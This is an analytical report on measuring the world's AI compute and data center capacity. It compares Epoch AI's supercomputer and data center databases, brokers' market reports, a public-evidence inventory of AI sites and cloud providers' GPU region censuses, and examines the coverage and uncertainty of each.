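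Epoch AI now marks this dataset as deprecated and refers users to its data center database. The older dataset is still useful for history, because it goes back to 2019 while the newer one mostly starts in 2024.

### What the web search found

Coverage is the compute on a list divided by all the AI compute that exists. Pilz and colleagues had no sales database to use as the denominator, so they collected news reports and analysts' estimates of how many chips of each type manufacturers had produced by the end of 2024:

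| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 (for China) | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
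| Total | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% |

The published coverage range for the H100 does not quite match the counts beside it, since 830,000 out of 2.5 to 4.5 million is 18–33%. The researchers searched for the H100, A100 and V100 by name, which may have slightly raised the coverage of those chips.

The total counts every chip equally, although the dataset's performance figures imply that a TPU v4 is only about a quarter as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. The search missed a larger share of the slower chips than of the faster ones. Weighting each chip type by its speed, and treating all TPUs as v4s, gives an estimate that the dataset covered roughly 14–21% of the compute.

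A second comparison used public reports of how many chips each company owned at the end of 2024. Most of these reports are about H100s or other Nvidia chips of the same generation, known as Hopper:

| Company | Reported chips | In the dataset | Published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 23% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
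| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |

For AWS, the paper's table gives 0% but its text gives 10%. According to a footnote, the researchers left out clusters of 20,000 H100s that AWS announced in 2023 because the company never said whether the chips were on one campus. Those chips would be exactly 10% of AWS's 200,000, so the text may come from a version that included them. The CoreWeave row has a similar problem. Its 57,000 chips are 33% of 175,000, but the published figure is 23%, which fits the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave reportedly had in total.

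The reported totals are also rough. For Microsoft, the researchers took an estimate that the company provided 19% of Nvidia's revenue in 2023, assumed the same share for 2024, and applied it to the uncertain total of H100s. Apple's 180,000 comes from an estimated 22,500 servers with eight chips each. Google's row leaves out its TPUs, which outnumber its H100s many times over. A figure such as Meta's 43% could therefore be far off, although the figures of 0% would be the same whatever the true totals are.

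Pilz and colleagues also checked whether the dataset included a system that could have carried out each of the 25 largest known training runs. It did for about half. They found official confirmation for only a third, and no match for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combining these checks with one for China, they estimated that the dataset covered 10–20% of all AI supercomputers.

### Why some owners publicize their chips

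Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers, and news of a successful installation helps them find more. The buyer may want publicity too, because a large cluster can impress investors. Google has less to gain from describing its TPU clusters, since it has mostly used those chips internally. Owners may also keep quiet so that competitors can't tell how much compute they have. When a hyperscaler does publish something, it usually describes its largest system and leaves out the dozens of smaller ones.

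This explanation does not fit every company. Meta runs its AI chips mainly for its own services, but it had the highest coverage of the eight companies. Apple and AWS both had large numbers of Nvidia chips, but the researchers could not place any of them at a specific site. Company policy seems to affect coverage at least as much as who designed the chip.

Still, the largest owners' incentives are a serious problem for any list that depends on announcements. According to Epoch AI, the five biggest US hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. As their share grows, a search for announcements will probably find less of the total. Governments tend to be much more open about their systems, so the dataset likely overstates the government share.

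Low coverage also makes the dataset sensitive to individual entries. xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, accounted for almost a quarter of the US compute in the dataset. Epoch AI nevertheless believes the overall distribution is "broadly representative". That may be true of broad national shares, which Pilz and colleagues could compare with other data, but the two tables show it isn't true of companies or chip types. The researchers avoid drawing conclusions about either.

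### From announcements to buildings

Epoch AI's second list, the AI Data Centers database, starts from buildings, which are harder to hide than chips. When it launched in November 2025, Epoch AI attributed 2.5 million H100e to the database's 13 US sites, or about 15% of the roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. The 470 systems in the earlier analysis covered about the same share.

The change of method helped most with chips that companies use themselves. Together, the TPUs in the older dataset had about as much 16-bit performance as 25,000 H100s. Google's Omaha site alone now has an estimated 199,000 H100 equivalents. A search for announcements could have missed nearly all of them.

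According to Epoch AI, the database had grown to 86 sites by September 16, 2026, and covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute. In late November it had 99 sites by Epoch AI's count, with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of total facility power. Its estimated share of global AI compute was 46% on December 3.

Thirteen more sites raised coverage by only two percentage points because the world's total compute capacity was growing too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that it grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate it would have grown by about 23% in the eleven weeks between the two estimates. With no new sites or buildings, coverage would have dropped from 44% to about 36%. To reach 46%, the compute on the list had to increase by about 28%.

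### How Epoch AI estimates the world total

The denominator for the newer database comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which estimates how many chips the main designers have delivered. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and a later version of the methodology adds the Chinese designer Cambricon. None of these companies regularly publishes exact sales by chip model, so Epoch AI estimates sales from company accounts, statements to investors, press reports and analysts' figures.

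Nvidia matters most, with over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The calculation starts with the revenue from computing products that Nvidia reports each quarter. Epoch AI removes a small amount for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using comments from earnings calls, and divides each part by an average price:

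Chips sold = revenue from that model ÷ average price per chip

The prices are estimates. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that H100s and H200s sold for between $25,000 and $32,000. Small differences within that range matter because the model attributes about $126 billion of lifetime revenue to these chips, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, through October 2025, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low. That is good for an estimate of this kind, but newer chips have more compute, so miscounting them causes a larger error in the estimate of total compute.

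Epoch AI uses different methods for the other designers. Google has its TPUs made through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue, then divides it by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For AMD, it relies mainly on the company's statement that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, it combines outside estimates, which for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

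Epoch AI has the least confidence in its Amazon figures. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that an earlier version of the method relied on two Amazon campuses in Epoch AI's own data center database, which together had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI judged that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips and put the total at about 2.5 million. Any coverage figure for Trainium2 based on that total would be near 50% even if the campus count was badly wrong, because the total was calculated from that count. The later version relies mainly on a sales volume that Amazon disclosed, which removes much of the circularity.

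### How large the total is now

The world total was above 15 million H100e when Epoch AI released the sales database on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Later Epoch AI figures imply a higher total for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's analysis of chip smuggling puts 660,000 H100e at about 3% of the world total, which implies about 22 million.

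If capacity kept growing at 2.6 times a year, deliveries would have reached 40 to 45 million H100e by the end of September 2026. The pace in this extrapolation is plausible, since Broadcom's TPU shipments alone came to 2 million H100e in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

The size of the listed sites allows a rough check. The five largest have about 1,100 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At the same ratio, the 99 sites would have about 17 million H100e, which is 46% of 37 million. The true number at the sites may be lower because older buildings have less compute per megawatt. A deployed total somewhat below 40 to 45 million is plausible because chips take time to install after delivery.

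Several features of the sales database push coverage up or down:

- It counts chips when they are ready for installation. If Epoch AI allows too little time for companies to get them running, the total is too high and coverage looks too low.
- It does not subtract retired chips, which also makes coverage look too low. Epoch AI expects the effect to be small because most of the compute is new.
- It leaves out smaller designers and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for their own use. Their absence makes the total too low and coverage too high.
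- Its records start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. Earlier chips are missing, but they would add little to the total.

### Why the range runs from 30% to 79%

Coverage is a ratio of two uncertain estimates. In the sales database, the top of most 90% intervals is about twice the bottom. The compute at the listed sites is uncertain mainly because a wrong guess about one large owner's chips affects the estimates for all of its sites.

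Fairly modest errors in opposite directions can produce the published range. If the listed sites had a quarter more compute than Epoch AI estimates and the world had a quarter less, coverage would be 77% instead of 46%. With the errors reversed, it would be 28%.

The rise from 15% to 44% is too large for these errors alone to explain, especially since the number of sites grew from 13 to 86. The change from 44% to 46% is much less certain, because revising the price of one Nvidia chip could be enough to erase it.

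### What the inclusion rules leave out

Even a precise coverage figure would not show whether the missing compute is in the same places as the listed compute, which depends partly on how Epoch AI chooses sites. Its database is mostly limited to data centers that started operating in 2024 or later, because Epoch AI wants to focus on facilities designed for AI.

The age limit applies to the data center, and the chips inside may be much newer. If a company refilled a 2019 building with the latest GPUs, the site could still fall outside the database. The limit would exclude little compute if it left out only older chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so all the chips sold by the end of 2024 came to only about 7 million H100e, roughly a sixth of the extrapolated total for autumn 2026.

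The size limit probably excludes more. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the usual threshold as about 100 MW of IT power at full buildout, so a small site can qualify if its owner is expanding it, and some listed sites are below 50 MW today. Planned sites count only once construction has started and completion seems reasonably likely, which in practice limits most forecasts to the next two or three years.

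Outside the United States, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites to make the coverage more balanced, so site counts aren't directly comparable between countries. A site in Malaysia may be listed when one of the same size in Ohio would be too small. Despite the lower size threshold abroad, most of the listed sites are American, including 15 in Texas. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization that uses Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were in China and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

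Because Epoch AI looks for large sites first, its list makes AI compute seem more concentrated than it is. The average listed site has about 160 MW of IT power, and the five largest have 28% of the list's total power. If the list covers 46% of the world's compute and the missing sites use about as much power per unit of compute, those five have about 13% of the world total.

On the same assumption, the missing 54% would need about 18 GW of IT power. That would fill around 370 sites of 50 MW each, compared with the 99 sites on the list. The ends of Epoch AI's interval give about 80 and about 730 sites. Some of the missing compute must be at larger or older sites, and some sites are far smaller than 50 MW, so these figures are only an indication of how many sites the map could be missing.

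The missing sites may well be in different places from the listed ones. Many of the new large campuses are in the American Midwest and South, near major power lines and fiber networks. A 20 MW site does not need a connection for hundreds of megawatts, and its owner can rent space in an existing building near a city. If many of the missing sites are like that, scaling up the listed sites to estimate the world total would overstate the share of compute in places such as rural Texas and understate the share in older data center markets.

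## Can AI sites be picked out of industry market reports and data center directories?

Real estate firms publish regular counts of data center capacity by metropolitan area, and directory companies sell lists of individual buildings. Both cover many of the older and smaller sites that Epoch AI's list leaves out. But they rarely record which buildings run AI chips, so researchers have tried to add that information. The most detailed attempt is a 2026 inventory of 9,946 data centers around the world.

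### What a market report counts

The best-known reports come from three commercial real estate firms, CBRE, JLL and Cushman & Wakefield. They use terms from office leasing but measure capacity in megawatts instead of floor space. Inventory is the existing capacity in a market, and vacancy is the share of it still available. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) defines net absorption as the amount newly occupied minus the amount newly vacated. The pipeline is capacity under construction or planned. Landlords usually charge by the kilowatt available to a tenant's equipment, so the figures for leased space are closer to IT power than to total facility power.

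In mid-2026 CBRE counted 10,903 MW of data center capacity in its eight primary North American markets, a third more than a year earlier. Northern Virginia had 4,496.5 MW, of which only 10.8 MW was available. Atlanta was second with 1,803 MW and Dallas-Fort Worth third with 1,433 MW.

The firms sometimes use the same term, such as "absorption", to mean different things. For the first half of 2026, CBRE's *State of the Market* gives absorption of 1,456 MW across the eight markets, while *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, a JLL release (Steele, 2026), gives 25 GW for North America. The larger area can't explain a difference that big. JLL says its figure is double that of a year earlier, which implies about 12 GW in the first half of 2025, but it counts only 9 GW of construction completed in all of 2025. JLL's absorption must therefore include commitments to occupy buildings that don't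 exist yet, so the 25 GW is not a measure of new capacity in operation.

### Different totals for Virginia

Northern Virginia is the largest market in these reports, and CBRE and JLL have each published figures for it at three recent dates. CBRE's earlier figures appear in GlobeSt's *US Data Center Capacity Reaches Record Levels But More Still Needed* (2025) and CBRE's *Northern Virginia Extends Lead as Largest U.S. Data Center Market in 2025* (2026). JLL's figures appear in two successive editions of its *North America Data Center Report* (JLL, 2025; Batson, 2026) and in the release by Steele.

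| Northern Virginia inventory (MW) | CBRE | JLL |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 3,480 | 5,574 |
| End of 2025 | 4,040 | 6,315 |
| Mid-2026 | 4,497 | nearly 7,000 |

JLL's figures are more than 50% higher than CBRE's throughout. In mid-2025 both firms counted colocation, so hyperscalers' own buildings don't explain the gap at that date. CBRE covers the wholesale market, meaning large leases, and quotes rents only for 250 kilowatts and up, whereas JLL also quotes them for smaller tenants. But small tenants alone seem unlikely to account for 2 GW.

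Cushman & Wakefield's *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World*, a May 2026 release, gives 11.3 GW in operation for all of Virginia. JLL's figures for Northern and Southern Virginia at the end of 2025 add up to 8.3 GW. The totals also differ when unfinished buildings are included. Cushman & Wakefield (2026) counted another 6.3 GW under construction in Virginia at the end of 2025, for a total of 17.6 GW. Half a year later, JLL counted only 13 GW of existing and unfinished capacity combined. The difference is about as large as CBRE's entire inventory for Northern Virginia.

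Estimates of existing capacity across the continent are closer. At the end of 2025, Cushman & Wakefield counted 43.4 GW in the Americas, including about 40.6 GW in the United States, while Batson gives 39 GW for North America. Pipeline figures differ much more. By mid-2026 JLL had 66 GW under construction in North America, whereas Cushman & Wakefield's *Americas Data Center Update* (2026) lists 37.7 GW for North and South America combined. These reports are therefore a reasonable guide to existing US capacity, but a poor guide to future capacity or the exact size of a single market.

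### Hyperscalers' own buildings and remote campuses

Until 2026, JLL's reports left out data centers that hyperscalers own and occupy. Its figure for Columbus, Ohio, rose from 506 MW in mid-2025 to 3,541 MW six months later. Developers added a little over 400 MW of colocation in that time, and nearly all the rest of the increase was 2,622 MW of hyperscaler-owned capacity that JLL had not previously counted. Across North America, hyperscaler-owned data centers make up 20 of the 39 GW in Batson's report, so a report limited to colocation would miss about half the capacity, including Amazon's New Carlisle campus and Meta's Prometheus.

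The new definition also lowers the vacancy rate, since a company that builds for itself has little reason to leave the space empty. JLL's rate for North America was 2.3% in mid-2025 under the old definition and 1% at the end of the year under the new one.

The same change had a puzzlingly small effect in Northern Virginia. JLL's figure rose by 741 MW in the second half of 2025, while CBRE's rose by 560 MW without any such change. The change therefore seems to have added only about 200 MW of hyperscaler-owned buildings to JLL's figure, even though Amazon has long built its own data centers in the region. JLL may have moved some capacity to its separate Southern Virginia market, which has 2,000 MW.

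Remote campuses are easy to miss because the reports follow established markets. CBRE's eight primary markets do not include Memphis, northern Indiana or West Texas, where Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Stargate Abilene are. Those eight markets contain less than a quarter of the US capacity that Cushman & Wakefield counts. Cushman & Wakefield's list of featured markets includes West Texas but not Memphis or northern Indiana, where the two largest sites in Epoch AI's database are. JLL added more than 40 markets at the end of 2025, including all three of these areas.

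A market report can come close to measuring AI capacity, but only while one AI campus makes up most of the market. Batson lists 573 MW for Memphis at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 had about 300 MW, and Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 at that time was 239 MW, for a total of about 540 MW. JLL lists 200 MW for West Texas, and the two buildings then running at Abilene had 206 MW of IT power.

Older data center markets mix AI with other uses, and a market total doesn't show the split. For example, *Data Centers 2026* (datacenterrichness, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Google's sites around Columbus exceed 1 GW, of which about 500 MW is for AI.

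JLL divides demand by type of customer. In 2026, according to Steele, hyperscalers accounted for 59%, "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) for 11%, and companies that only develop AI for 7%. These categories don't isolate AI demand, because a hyperscaler can use the same lease for language models or for email. Counting only the last two groups gives 18%, which leaves out all the AI work of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, while counting all hyperscaler demand as AI would greatly overstate the total.

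Conversions make AI sites even harder to pick out, because a building could change from ordinary cloud computing to AI without any change in its power capacity. CBRE reports that owners of air-cooled buildings are adding liquid cooling for GPU racks. Those racks need so much power that a small number of them often use the building's supply, leaving part of the floor underused.

### Brokers, directories and data that researchers cannot publish

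CBRE, JLL and Cushman & Wakefield earn money when companies lease, buy, finance or manage property. CBRE also invests in and develops real estate. A shortage of space is good for that business, and it is a major theme of all their reports. Batson calls 1% vacancy "a powerful statistic that challenges bubble concerns", and the Columbus page of the same report gives contact details for two JLL executives. The inventory may still be accurate, because brokers who negotiate leases know things about a market that outsiders don't. But the firms have a stake in their forecasts, and JLL says it has not independently verified its sources.

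Several research firms specialize in data centers. Datacenterrichness recommends datacenterHawk in Dallas for its detailed market analysis, DC Byte in London for its reports on major markets, and Synergy Research Group for its quarterly reports on hyperscalers. Directories such as Baxtel, Cloudscene and Data Center Map list individual facilities.

A paid directory has gaps too. Guidi and colleagues bought a list of 675 US hyperscale data centers from Baxtel, but it gave the floor area of only 392. Their own checks raised that to 403, the number of sites in their study. Their data use agreement with Baxtel prevents them from publishing the list, but they released their code, artificial site records with similar statistics, and totals by region. Other researchers can use these to check the calculations, but not to find out whether a particular building is missing.

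*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) uses an updated list of 472 sites totaling 20 GW, but withholds their locations as commercially sensitive. The list includes 2,621 MW in Ohio, within a megawatt of JLL's figure for hyperscaler-owned capacity in Columbus. The two figures may share a source, or the match may be a coincidence. The list includes 4,199 MW in Virginia, far below Cushman & Wakefield's 11.3 GW. Some of that gap must be data centers that aren't hyperscale, but outsiders can't tell how much without the site list.

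### An inventory of AI sites from public evidence

Xiaoyu Xie and Sangwon Suh of Tsinghua University developed a method in 2026 that tries to separate AI sites from other data centers. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* and use it to estimate emissions. They used commercial directories to find and cross-check sites, but took the facts about each site from 14,939 public web pages by operators, governments, utilities and others. After merging duplicate records and combining buildings on the same campus, they had 9,946 facilities. They plan to publish the full inventory, which would make it much easier to check than a licensed directory.

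They then looked for evidence of AI at particular sites. They searched 2,280 records and found 451 candidates, 181 of which met the criteria for a facility with AI-specific or AI-optimized equipment. An announcement that a company was buying GPUs would not be enough unless it linked the chips to a site.

Xie and colleagues left the other facilities "unresolved" rather than labeling them free of AI, because operators often don't disclose what they install. Pilz and colleagues, for example, could not locate Apple's Nvidia chips. If Xie and colleagues had treated every site whose operator disclosed nothing as a negative example, their model would have learned to recognize companies that publicize their chips. They instead used positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a model on some known positive cases and a large group whose status is unknown.

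Their model is a gradient-boosted decision tree. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether a site has liquid cooling or more than a certain amount of power. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. The inputs were power capacity, rack density, cooling type, use of liquid cooling, PUE and facility size. The researchers then condensed the patterns into simple threshold rules that combine different kinds of evidence.

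To test a rule, they applied it to companies that the model had not seen in training. This guards against a model that merely learns that Meta's sites, for example, tend to have AI. They measured the result as enrichment:

Enrichment = share of known AI sites among those the rule selects ÷ share of known AI sites in the whole test group

If 2% of the test group has direct evidence of AI and 10% of the selected sites do, the enrichment is 5. A high value is encouraging, but it counts only documented AI. The 181 sites with public evidence may well be newer, larger and more likely to use liquid cooling than AI sites without it. A rule that finds more sites like them would score well but could still miss Amazon's standard Trainium buildings or a few GPU racks in an old colocation center.

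### Weights that are not probabilities

Each confirmed facility counts in full. For facilities near the boundary, Xie and colleagues repeated the classification 5,000 times with random disturbances and recorded how often the facility ended up in the AI group:

Weight = number of runs that put the facility in the AI group ÷ 5,000

A 200 MW site that landed in the AI group 3,000 times would have a weight of 0.6 and add 120 MW to the total.

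A weight of 0.6 measures how stable the site's classification is when the evidence changes a little. Xie and colleagues reject reading it as a 60% chance that the site runs AI, or as a sign that AI uses 60% of the site's electricity. If the rules mistook a certain type of ordinary cloud building for an AI site, the mistake could be perfectly stable, and the building would then have a weight close to 1.

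Each site also needs a power figure, which the researchers take from the first available of nine types of estimate. Reported IT power or validated site power comes first. The next options use the number of racks, the floor area or the building. For racks, the formula is:

IT power in MW = number of racks × typical kilowatts per rack ÷ 1,000

A fixed order is safer than taking the highest of several estimates, which would inflate the total. But the number of AI chips comes near the end of the order, so the figure for most sites probably isn't based directly on how many chips are there.

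Annual electricity use is the power multiplied by 8,760 hours and by factors for how much of the project has materialized, how recently it opened and how heavily it runs. If the power figure covers only IT equipment, the result is also multiplied by PUE. For 2024, this gave 57.2 terawatt-hours (TWh), with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 54.8 to 59.1. The range is narrow because the simulation varied inputs such as opening dates and load but not which sites counted as AI, the largest source of uncertainty.

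### Does 13.8 GW fit the number of chips?

The inventory lists 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity in 2024, about two thirds of it in the United States. That seems to be more power than the AI chips sold by then could use. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by about the end of 2025 would need just over 10 GW, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025.

The two figures conflict partly because they cover different things. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so 15 million of them, Epoch AI's total at the time, would need 10.5 GW. The 10 GW estimate therefore seems to cover only the chips. Servers, networks and cooling can double the power needed.

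A fairer test starts with the chips that existed at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's lower and higher figures for the world total at the end of 2025 imply roughly 5 to 7 million H100e a year earlier. DayOne's first two buildings at Nusajaya, which were running by the end of 2024, have about 680 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At that ratio, the world's AI chips needed 7 to 10 GW of IT power, or roughly 9 to 14 GW of total facility power with a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. Older chips would raise the estimate somewhat, and chips not yet installed would lower it.

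So 13.8 GW is at the top of the plausible range for all the AI chips in the world combined. The largest owners disclose so little that the inventory is very unlikely to include all of their chips, so some of the 13.8 GW must be for something other than AI chips.

Mixed-use sites are the most likely explanation. Xie and colleagues include them in their definition, and the weight does not reduce a site's power to the share used for AI. A confirmed site like Google's in Columbus would therefore add its full 1 GW, although SemiAnalysis attributes only half of that to AI. If half were typical, the inventory would contain about 7 GW of actual AI capacity, or 50–80% of the world total, which is still high for a search of public evidence but not absurd. The inventory can't confirm this explanation because it doesn't divide any site's power between AI and other work.

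### The Tennessee figure

The inventory lists 1.1 GW for Tennessee in 2024. Colossus, the state's best-known AI site, needed roughly 300 MW in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, and less in 2024, when it was still growing. At least 800 MW of the inventory's figure would therefore have to come from other sites in the state.

For the year to March 2026, Guidi and Dominici report only 480 MW of hyperscale capacity on the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which covers nearly all of Tennessee and parts of neighboring states. That figure may leave out Colossus, but adding all of Colossus would bring the total to about 780 MW. Mixed use can't easily explain the remaining gap, because the 480 MW already includes hyperscalers' ordinary computing. Smaller colocation sites might fill some of it, though few of them would qualify as AI-oriented.

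The figure fits the end of 2025 better. JLL's 573 MW for Memphis at that date, which must include the first cluster of Colossus 2, plus the 480 MW on the Tennessee Valley grid comes to about 1,050 MW. The inventory may therefore have assigned later construction to 2024. Xie and colleagues treat a campus as one facility with one opening year, so if they combined Colossus 1 and 2, they could have given some of the expansion the original site's opening date. Their emissions estimate for Tennessee also supports this explanation, since on-site gas turbines raise it far above the grid average, and Colossus is the obvious site with such turbines. This is an inference, but checking the published inventory should confirm it or rule it out.

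An error of several hundred megawatts matters much more for one state's total than for the world total. The inventory's figures for states with a single fast-growing campus need the most checking.

### When a language model predicts the sites

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) gave a language model a much larger role. The study collected company reports, policy documents and news about Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. For each company, software retrieved relevant passages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini predicted where the company was likely to build between 2025 and 2030. The study did not cover SpaceXAI or CoreWeave, so a site like Colossus could not appear.

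The tone of the documents affects the prediction. Each region gets a sentiment score, from −1 for negative language to +1 for positive, and a score for how relevant the retrieved text is:

Likelihood of expansion = (sentiment × relevance) ÷ sum of the same product for all regions

A company that writes positively about investing in Ireland therefore raises Ireland's share. The published formula can also produce a negative "probability" for a region with negative sentiment. Positive language may be some guide to where companies invest, but companies also have reasons to sound positive about places where they are only negotiating.

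The model then supplied the number of chips at each site, their power draw and how heavily they run, with short notes on its assumptions. Chen and colleagues had the model fill in numbers that the documents may not contain, whereas Pilz and colleagues had used a language model only to extract what web pages stated.

They report only one check, on total electricity. They project that the six companies will use 239 to 295 TWh in 2030. They compare this with 265 TWh, which they get by taking the International Energy Agency's forecast of 945 TWh for all data centers and assuming that hyperscalers use 70% of it and that the six companies account for 40% of the hyperscalers' use. But elsewhere in the paper they put hyperscalers at about 41% of world data center capacity, and the six companies at 70–75% of hyperscale or cloud-linked capacity. Using both of these shares gives 271 to 291 TWh, which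 is also within the projected range. Changing only the hyperscaler share gives 155 TWh, and changing only the six companies' share gives more than 460 TWh.

Even a perfect match would not show that the predicted locations are right. Chen and colleagues start from 118 TWh in 2024 and assume that the electricity use of existing sites grows by 10% a year, reaching 209 TWh by 2030 before any new sites are added. Most of the projected total therefore comes from an assumed growth rate and would stay the same if every new site were in the wrong country. A test of the locations would withhold documents published after a certain date, have the model predict new sites, and compare its predictions with the campuses that companies later built.

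## What do cloud providers' region lists show about where AI chips are?

Cloud providers' catalogs name the chips offered in each region, because customers need to know what they can rent and where. Real estate reports and directories rarely record which chips a building contains. A region is a named area where the provider has a cluster of connected data centers. Some regions offer the newest GPUs, some only old ones, and many none. An Oxford-led team has used these catalogs to compare countries, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, now collects the data automatically.

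### The census of October 2023

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first map of this kind in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They covered six "public" cloud providers, whose services are open to any paying customer: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to list every region and record whether customers could rent any of five Nvidia GPUs there: the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020), the H100 (then the most powerful), and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China to get around US export controls. They then matched each region's name to a city and added up the regions in each country.

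The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the GPUs. Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted the world's countries into three groups according to the best chip on offer:

- The "Compute North" had A100s or H100s, which are suitable for training AI models. It consisted of the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, the United Kingdom and India.
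- The "Compute South" had nothing better than the V100, which is more useful for running finished models. Its 13 members included Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but also Switzerland and Taiwan, the home of the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.
- The "Compute Desert" was everywhere else. Nine of its countries, such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates, had cloud regions without GPUs, and the rest had no regions.

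The data don't support as firm a division as the names suggest. Ten of the 15 smaller members of the Compute North had only one region with A100s. If a single provider had withdrawn the chip, Germany or Canada would have moved to the Compute South. Italy and Sweden would have moved to the Compute Desert, because the A100 was the only GPU offered there.

### Counting regions and measuring capacity

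China had more GPU regions than the United States, but its lead depended entirely on older chips:

| Regions in October 2023 | China | United States | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cloud regions | 36 | 27 | 124 |
| Offering at least one listed GPU | 27 | 22 | 52 |
| Offering the V100 | 19 | 17 | 45 |
| Offering the A100 | 9 | 18 | 21 |
| Offering the H100 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The one H100 region outside the United States was in the Netherlands.

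Even the H100 row does not measure capacity, because a region with one eight-GPU server counts as much as one with 100,000 GPUs. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscalers, partly to find out how many chips the regions had. None would or could give a number. One said that hyperscalers like to seem "almost omnipotent", but that some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them.

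The experts generally agreed that an American region probably had more GPUs of a given type than a region elsewhere. The researchers concluded that data on quantities would probably show a larger American lead. That seems likely for most countries, but the researchers also note that Chinese regions might have more V100s to make up for the chip's lower speed. Without data on quantities, nobody can tell how much that narrowed the gap.

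Weighting projects by investment, instead of counting them equally, can change a comparison a great deal. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States, using public information. American companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the investment. Investment is only a rough proxy for compute, and about half of the projects had no identified operator. Still, a simple count would have greatly understated the American companies' role.

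US export controls barred Nvidia from selling the H100 in China. Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that the restrictions "appear to have worked", since no provider was renting out H100s, H800s or A800s in the country. But one of their experts pointed out that a Chinese cloud provider would be foolish to advertise smuggled GPUs, because it could lose the right to buy other chips from Nvidia. Any smuggled chips were more likely to be in private clusters. The catalogs therefore show that companies were not openly renting out the controlled chips, but they are weaker evidence about whether the chips were in China.

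Most other countries had old chips too, and export controls can't explain that. The experts suggested that new GPUs reach American regions first, and that providers prefer a few large training clusters to many small ones. Developers can send a training job to the United States with little loss of performance. A voice assistant needs servers near its users to respond quickly, which may be why V100s were spread more widely than A100s.

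### The 2025 update

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated their census with data from the end of 2024 and added three European providers: Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. They estimate in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) that the nine companies together have about 70% of the global public cloud market.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI accelerators (GPUs and other AI chips such as TPUs). A New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald (2025) says the regions with accelerators are in 32 countries, while ITPro says 33. According to ITPro, 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had chips suitable only for running them.

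The number of accelerator regions rose from 22 to 26 in the United States and fell from 27 to 22 in China. The lower count does not mean that China lost AI capacity. Pilz and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had made about a million H20s for the Chinese market by the end of 2024, and the H20 was not yet on sale at the time of the first census. A provider that stopped renting out V100s in five regions and filled one private campus with H20s would lower the count while adding a great deal of compute.

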